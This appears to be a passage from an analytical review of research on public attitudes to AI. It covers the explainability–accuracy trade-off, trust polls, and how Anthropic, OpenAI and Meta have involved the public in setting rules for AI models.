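The review's only piece of peer research illustrates another limit of surveys. Participants in that study, which concerned digital health services, complained that nobody had told them about new services, let alone consulted them. One interviewee, who worked with people whom services describe as having "complex needs", thought the real problem was that the system would not adapt to these people. A questionnaire about the benefits and risks of a health app would treat the service as a given and record them, if it reached them at all, as lacking digital skills. The 2024 survey probably missed many of them because its sample, as the institute acknowledges, under-represents people with few digital skills.

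### Do people want explanations at the cost of accuracy?

Some AI systems are accurate but too complex for anyone to explain how they reach a particular decision. A simpler system may be easier to explain but make more mistakes. The review states that people think it important to understand AI decisions "even if that reduces the accuracy", and cites six sources. One of them has a title that points the other way: Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people. ("Interpretability" here means that people can understand how a system reaches its decisions.)

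Their early studies support the review. Representative samples in the UK and the US rated the importance of explanations at about 3.7 out of 5 across 20 uses of AI, and higher where more was at stake. But for these questions, respondents were told to assume that the AI was accurate, so they didn't have to consider giving up accuracy for an explanation.

The researchers then asked participants to choose a point on a slider between a completely accurate AI that nobody could explain and a completely explainable AI that was "not at all accurate". The cases included allocating vaccines, hiring staff and assigning standby seats on flights. On average, people leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high.

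This result is weaker than the paper's title implies. In the larger of the two trade-off studies, with 1,344 people, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint. One end of the slider also represented a system that is always wrong, which nobody would want. Nussberger and colleagues concede that defining accuracy in terms of fewer mistakes may have made it more attractive. Both samples were American, so the paper does not show how British people would make the choice.

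The review also cites a better test, held in Britain in 2019. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries of 18 people each, in Manchester and Coventry. Over five days the jurors heard from experts and compared three imaginary systems. The first explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. The second was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation. The third was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

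The jurors' votes depended on the decision that the system would make:

| Decision | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 3% | 6% | 92% |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| Criminal justice, judging the risk of reoffending | 42% | 36% | 22% |

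Jurors gave sensible reasons for the difference. A stroke patient needs the right diagnosis quickly, and doctors do not usually explain how they reached it. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time. In criminal justice, jurors thought the data might be biased and an explanation would help people challenge an unfair decision.

The choice of witnesses was not perfectly balanced. In the medical cases, they included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, who could describe what an error would mean. For recruitment and criminal justice, jurors heard from people who would operate the systems, but not from any job applicant or defendant. The two juries also split differently on recruitment. Even so, jurors voted almost unanimously for the unexplained system in both medical cases, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference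 for explanations. Yet the institute's report on its 2022 survey cites these juries as evidence that people prioritise explainability over accuracy, the opposite of the medical results.

The institute's own surveys seem to contradict the juries. In 2024, only 8% of respondents said accuracy mattered more than an explanation, while 62% thought an explanation should always accompany a decision. But that 62% includes the 37% who wanted humans to make the decisions, and their answers cannot show how they would choose between accuracy and explanation if an AI made them. The question also named no particular decision and gave no figures for accuracy, so somebody could insist on explanations in general and still choose a more accurate stroke diagnosis that came without one.

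The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the review's opening statement. People value explanations, and will accept some loss of accuracy to get one when they could use it to contest a decision or improve their prospects. They are much less willing when a mistake could kill them. The review comes close to this a few lines later, where it says that the trade-off depends on context, and it should have presented that as its finding.

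Van der Veer and colleagues argue that a universal right to an explanation could work against patients, and recommend separate rules for each field. They also note that a simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one, so there isn't always a trade-off between accuracy and explanation. The ICO helped to fund the juries, and the researchers say the findings informed the guidance on explaining AI decisions that the ICO wrote with the Alan Turing Institute.

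### Is public distrust a warning or an obstacle?

The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* reports that 39% of UK adults see AI as a risk to the economy and 20% see it as an opportunity. Lack of trust was a barrier to adoption for 38%. The poll covered 3,727 people in May and June 2025, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*.

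The Tony Blair Institute calls this a serious problem because distrust slows the spread of useful technology and threatens the government's plans for growth. The Oxford Internet Institute, where one of the report's authors works, adds that governments have a legitimate role in "building healthy public attitudes" as well as in making AI safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 review objects that efforts to build trust often aim to make the public more trusting, when they should aim to make companies and governments more trustworthy.

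Each position is right about some uses of AI. A patient who refuses an accurate cancer scan out of general suspicion is worse off, while a claimant is right to distrust an error-prone benefits system. Polls cannot distinguish these cases because they measure how worried people are, not how well the systems work.

The two sides are closer than they sound. The Tony Blair Institute also wants good governance, and Parker argues that strict regulation would lead to faster adoption because it would give people confidence. Her evidence is that 72% said laws would make them more comfortable with AI. But people don't always predict their own feelings well, and neither survey could test this prediction because Britain had no general AI law.

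Many people also have doubts about those who would write and enforce the law. GovAI finds that trust in governments is often middling at best. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of opinion research by the American think tank Brookings, reports that people in the US and UK broadly support regulation but trust neither governments nor technology companies to carry it out effectively on their own. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's late-2025 poll, 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI.

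## Do commercial AI labs give the public a say?

The companies that build AI systems make many decisions about how those systems behave before any regulator sees them. In June 2023, four researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute published *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), a study of whether the public has any part in those decisions. It examined how commercial AI labs understand public participation, which approaches they use and what obstacles they face. The Institute published a longer version for policymakers, also titled *Going public* (2023), that December.

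The evidence comes from 12 video interviews, each an hour long, held between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine interviewees worked at AI labs, from start-ups to large companies. The other three were outside experts on participation who knew the industry. The researchers approached people who had shown an interest in participatory or responsible AI, used their own contacts and asked interviewees to suggest others. Three interviewees refused to be quoted.

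Lara Groves, the lead author, labelled the recurring ideas in the transcripts with 71 codes, which she later reduced to 56. The team grouped these into six themes: conditions inside the company, commercial pressures, conditions across the industry, social and moral concerns, the purpose of participation, and methods.

### What practitioners meant by participation

Most interviewees thought participation was good for society. They hoped it would include people the industry usually ignores, share power and make companies more accountable. Many also thought it was good for business, because a company that listens to people can make products they want and improve its reputation. Several expected only the business argument to persuade shareholders.

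Interviewees named 19 methods, ranging from user testing and surveys to citizens' juries and cooperatives. But most were describing methods they had heard of, and few could give details of a project they had worked on. They mentioned consultation most often, usually with specialists in fields such as law, health or education. One practitioner at a large company said these specialists sign non-disclosure agreements and the company owns the resulting work. Two interviewees suggested that releasing a model openly might count as participation, although this lets outsiders use the model without giving them a say in what the company does next.

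Groves and colleagues rated some of the methods generously when they placed them on Arnstein's ladder. They put citizens' juries among the "degrees of citizen power", but most juries can only advise. The institute's own 2021 framework puts deliberation no higher than "involve", the third of its five levels. A lab could therefore hold a jury, ignore its advice and still appear near the top of the ladder.

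### Five obstacles

The first obstacle is that participation takes time and money. A company has to build relationships with people before it needs anything from them. Product teams work to tight deadlines, and one practitioner said that anyone proposing public involvement is working against a team whose goal is to "ship product". Another would have spent more time on public engagement if the company had not urgently needed to make its language models more truthful. Many practitioners also lacked training in social research or experience with community groups.

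Responsibility for this work is also split between teams. A policy or ethics team might see the need for a project, while the engineers who would have to act on the results work on other teams. One practitioner described a company with one team studying users and another wanting to study policymakers, which left the question "whose job is it?" The teams most likely to do this work were also at risk of being cut. Meta dissolved its responsible innovation team in September 2022, and Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023.

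Some practitioners held back from involving the public because they feared exploiting participants. They worried about participation washing, which means involving people only for show. One had been told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The same person said a company could talk to a few Black people and then treat their approval as proof of fairness. An outside expert had attended meetings where those in charge took the expert's presence as approval of their plans. Some interviewees wondered whether it would be better not to involve the public at all, which is understandable but would leave every decision with the company.

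Labs also have little reason to publish what they do. One interviewee thought that describing a project in detail could reveal intellectual property. Another said that people who take on this work get little support and may be "raked over the coals" in public. Outside pressure did not seem to help either. One practitioner said that five years of headlines about the industry's practices had not affected share prices or revenue.

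The last obstacle is the lack of a clear context of use, which is most serious for general-purpose models. The December paper describes Sepsis Watch, a hospital tool for detecting sepsis. Clinicians defined the problem it should solve and advised on the data, and two nurses helped develop the model. All of them were professionals rather than members of the public, but the example shows how organisers can work out whom to ask, and what to ask them, when a tool has a specific use.

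A general-purpose model might be used both to help a student write an essay and to run part of a benefits system. Its developer cannot list everyone it will affect, and participants cannot easily weigh benefits against harms without knowing how it will be used. Even if participants agree on how a benefits system should treat claimants, another company may build that system, and the model's developer does not control everything that others build with it. One interviewee recalled that a public discussion of AI models in general lacked focus and that the company did not find it useful.

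The December paper is inconsistent about how serious this obstacle is. Its executive summary says participation in general-purpose models needs more research, but a later chapter says the methods are "not well-suited" to such models. The interviews support only the milder statement, because a few practitioners' doubts and one unsuccessful discussion cannot rule out better methods.

### How much can twelve interviews establish?

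Groves and colleagues conclude that participation in commercial labs was piecemeal, gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the companies. One practitioner said that the public "doesn't meaningfully participate" at their company.

The sample can show that these obstacles exist and how they work in particular companies, but not how common each one is or which matters most. The researchers sent 47 personal invitations, and 12 people explicitly declined. All the interviewees worked in North America or Europe, and the researchers could not interview several people in different parts of each large company.

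Most interviewees already favoured participation, so the study is weak evidence of what other AI developers think of it. But even these supporters struggled to describe participation projects at their own companies, so there were probably few. However, some interviewees may have been unaware of projects, since the study also found that teams often do not know what their colleagues are doing, and others may have kept quiet to protect commercial secrets.

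The researchers did not interview members of the public who had taken part in a lab's project, which further weakens the finding about power. Staff can say whether a company acted on the results, but participants might have valued the experience for other reasons or noticed failings that staff missed.

The interviews also began before OpenAI released ChatGPT and ended about two months afterwards, so they cannot show how labs responded once chatbots were widely used and companies began to call for public input.

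The December paper makes no firm policy recommendations. It calls for labs to test participation openly, for civil society groups and the public to lead the development of standards, and for research on including the public in audits and impact assessments. It also suggests that governments could require participation when they buy AI systems, or eventually make it a legal duty. Only those last two would put much pressure on an unwilling company.

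### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains them partly on a list of principles it calls a constitution. The December paper objects that the public had no say in choosing these principles. By then, Anthropic had already published an experiment in which the public did have a say.

Anthropic's partner was the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that considers public input crucial because AI will affect how people work and communicate on a mass scale. Anthropic also saw benefits in disclosing a model's values in plain language and in tailoring models to particular communities.

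For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults, broadly representative by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training could not fulfil, leaving 275 statements.

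The software divided participants into two groups by how they voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated share of one group that agreed by the estimated share of the other. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.72, just below the effective cutoff of 0.723. A statement with 95% support in one group and 55% in the other scored only 0.52, even though a majority of each group agreed with it.

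About half the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored about the same on language and mathematics tests, but the one with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability.

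This is unusually direct but narrow evidence for the institute's claim that involving the public can improve decisions. The tests did not measure how closely either model followed its constitution, and they compared the public version with only one company's principles at one time. The researchers also made many choices for the participants. They wrote 21 opening statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution, and limited the public version to the same number of ideas as Anthropic's.

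Participants' votes largely determined the research model's rules, which gave them more power than consultation usually does. The exercise was only a consultation for Anthropic's products, because Huang and colleagues record no commitment to use the results in Claude. According to Anthropic's model card for Claude 3, published in March 2024, the company added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. This changed a product, but Anthropic chose which principle to adopt.

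*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but objects that the selection method is a kind of majority rule, since the chosen principles also govern the model when dissenters use it. The scoring partly answers this objection, because a bare majority was not enough for a principle to be chosen. But it protected only the two groups that the software identified, and a smaller minority spread across both could still lose every vote.

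*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that the process offers no formal guarantees. It recommends borrowing from the mathematical study of elections, particularly methods for choosing several winners. Some of these methods guarantee every large enough group a share of the seats on a committee, and a similar rule could guarantee such a group some of the principles in a constitution.

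### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, offered grants in May 2023 for experiments in democratic ways of setting rules for AI. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the projects ran into difficulties because public opinion shifted often, the selection of participants was biased, and views on polarising issues were hard to combine.

OpenAI later sought public input on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reported pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which the company said had informed some changes. A fuller exercise followed that August, and in *Collective alignment* (2025) the company said that no single person or institution should decide how an ideal AI behaves for everyone.

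About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the US, and all had to be able to read English. Each reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time.

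Participants were not asked to read the Model Spec, so the 80% figure measures their agreement with one model's interpretation of it, not their approval of the document. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced this interpretation, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the document.

Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. One accepted change clarified that the models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or candidate, as long as it does not exploit the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise, gives both the old and new wording. The old wording already allowed "general persuasive political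 content", so the change was modest.

Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. Many also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OwnYourAI reports that OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed the change until it had done more work on safeguards.

The exercise fits the institute's "consult" level. OpenAI listened and reported what it had accepted and refused, but it was not bound by the results and did not check its final proposals with the participants. It also conceded that a heavily automated process might not seem legitimate enough. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in collective alignment to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves.

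Meta's best-known exercise was larger and gave people more chance to deliberate. In 2022 it worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab to bring together several thousand people from more than 30 countries to discuss proposals for handling bullying and harassment on its services. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls it a useful "proof of concept" but identifies no rule that Meta changed as a result. One of the project's advisers thought participants could have had more power over the decision. Meta later indicated it might use the same approach for generative AI.

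### Should the results bind a company?

These projects weaken two of the obstacles that practitioners described in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI both published their methods and data, so companies sometimes see a benefit in disclosure. They may gain a better reputation with a public that distrusts technology companies, which is also why participation washing remains a risk. Both companies also managed to consult people about general-purpose models by asking about the model's principles or its answers instead of trying to predict every use.

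Asking about general principles can make people seem to agree more than they do. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation, but they note that people who share a principle may disagree about how to apply it. When OpenAI showed people specific answers, the largest gaps between their views and the Model Spec were on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of a dataset on people's preferences, argues that the pursuit of a single aligned model rests on an "illusion of consensus". It recommends more open and participatory decisions, along with models that adapt to different users.

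The finding that participants have no decision-making power has held up better. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) also criticises several projects that collect training data from under-represented groups for giving participants no power over the final model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that companies have explored democratic approaches without meaningfully adopting them. That is slightly too harsh, since Anthropic and OpenAI did make changes, but those changes were small and the companies chose them.

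A company has good reasons not to promise to do whatever participants want. A thousand recruits have no mandate from the millions of other people who use a chatbot. OpenAI's participants also judged individual answers without considering wider risks, such as mass political manipulation, so their support for tailored political content was a poor basis for a rule.

But OpenAI designed the exercise that way. It could have explained the risks, given people time to discuss them, as in a citizens' jury, and then asked again. OpenAI says it needs more deliberation and expert input before making more consequential changes. If an informed group still disagreed with it, OpenAI would have to justify its refusal on other grounds. At present it can publish its reasons, as it did in 2025, or stop consulting the public.
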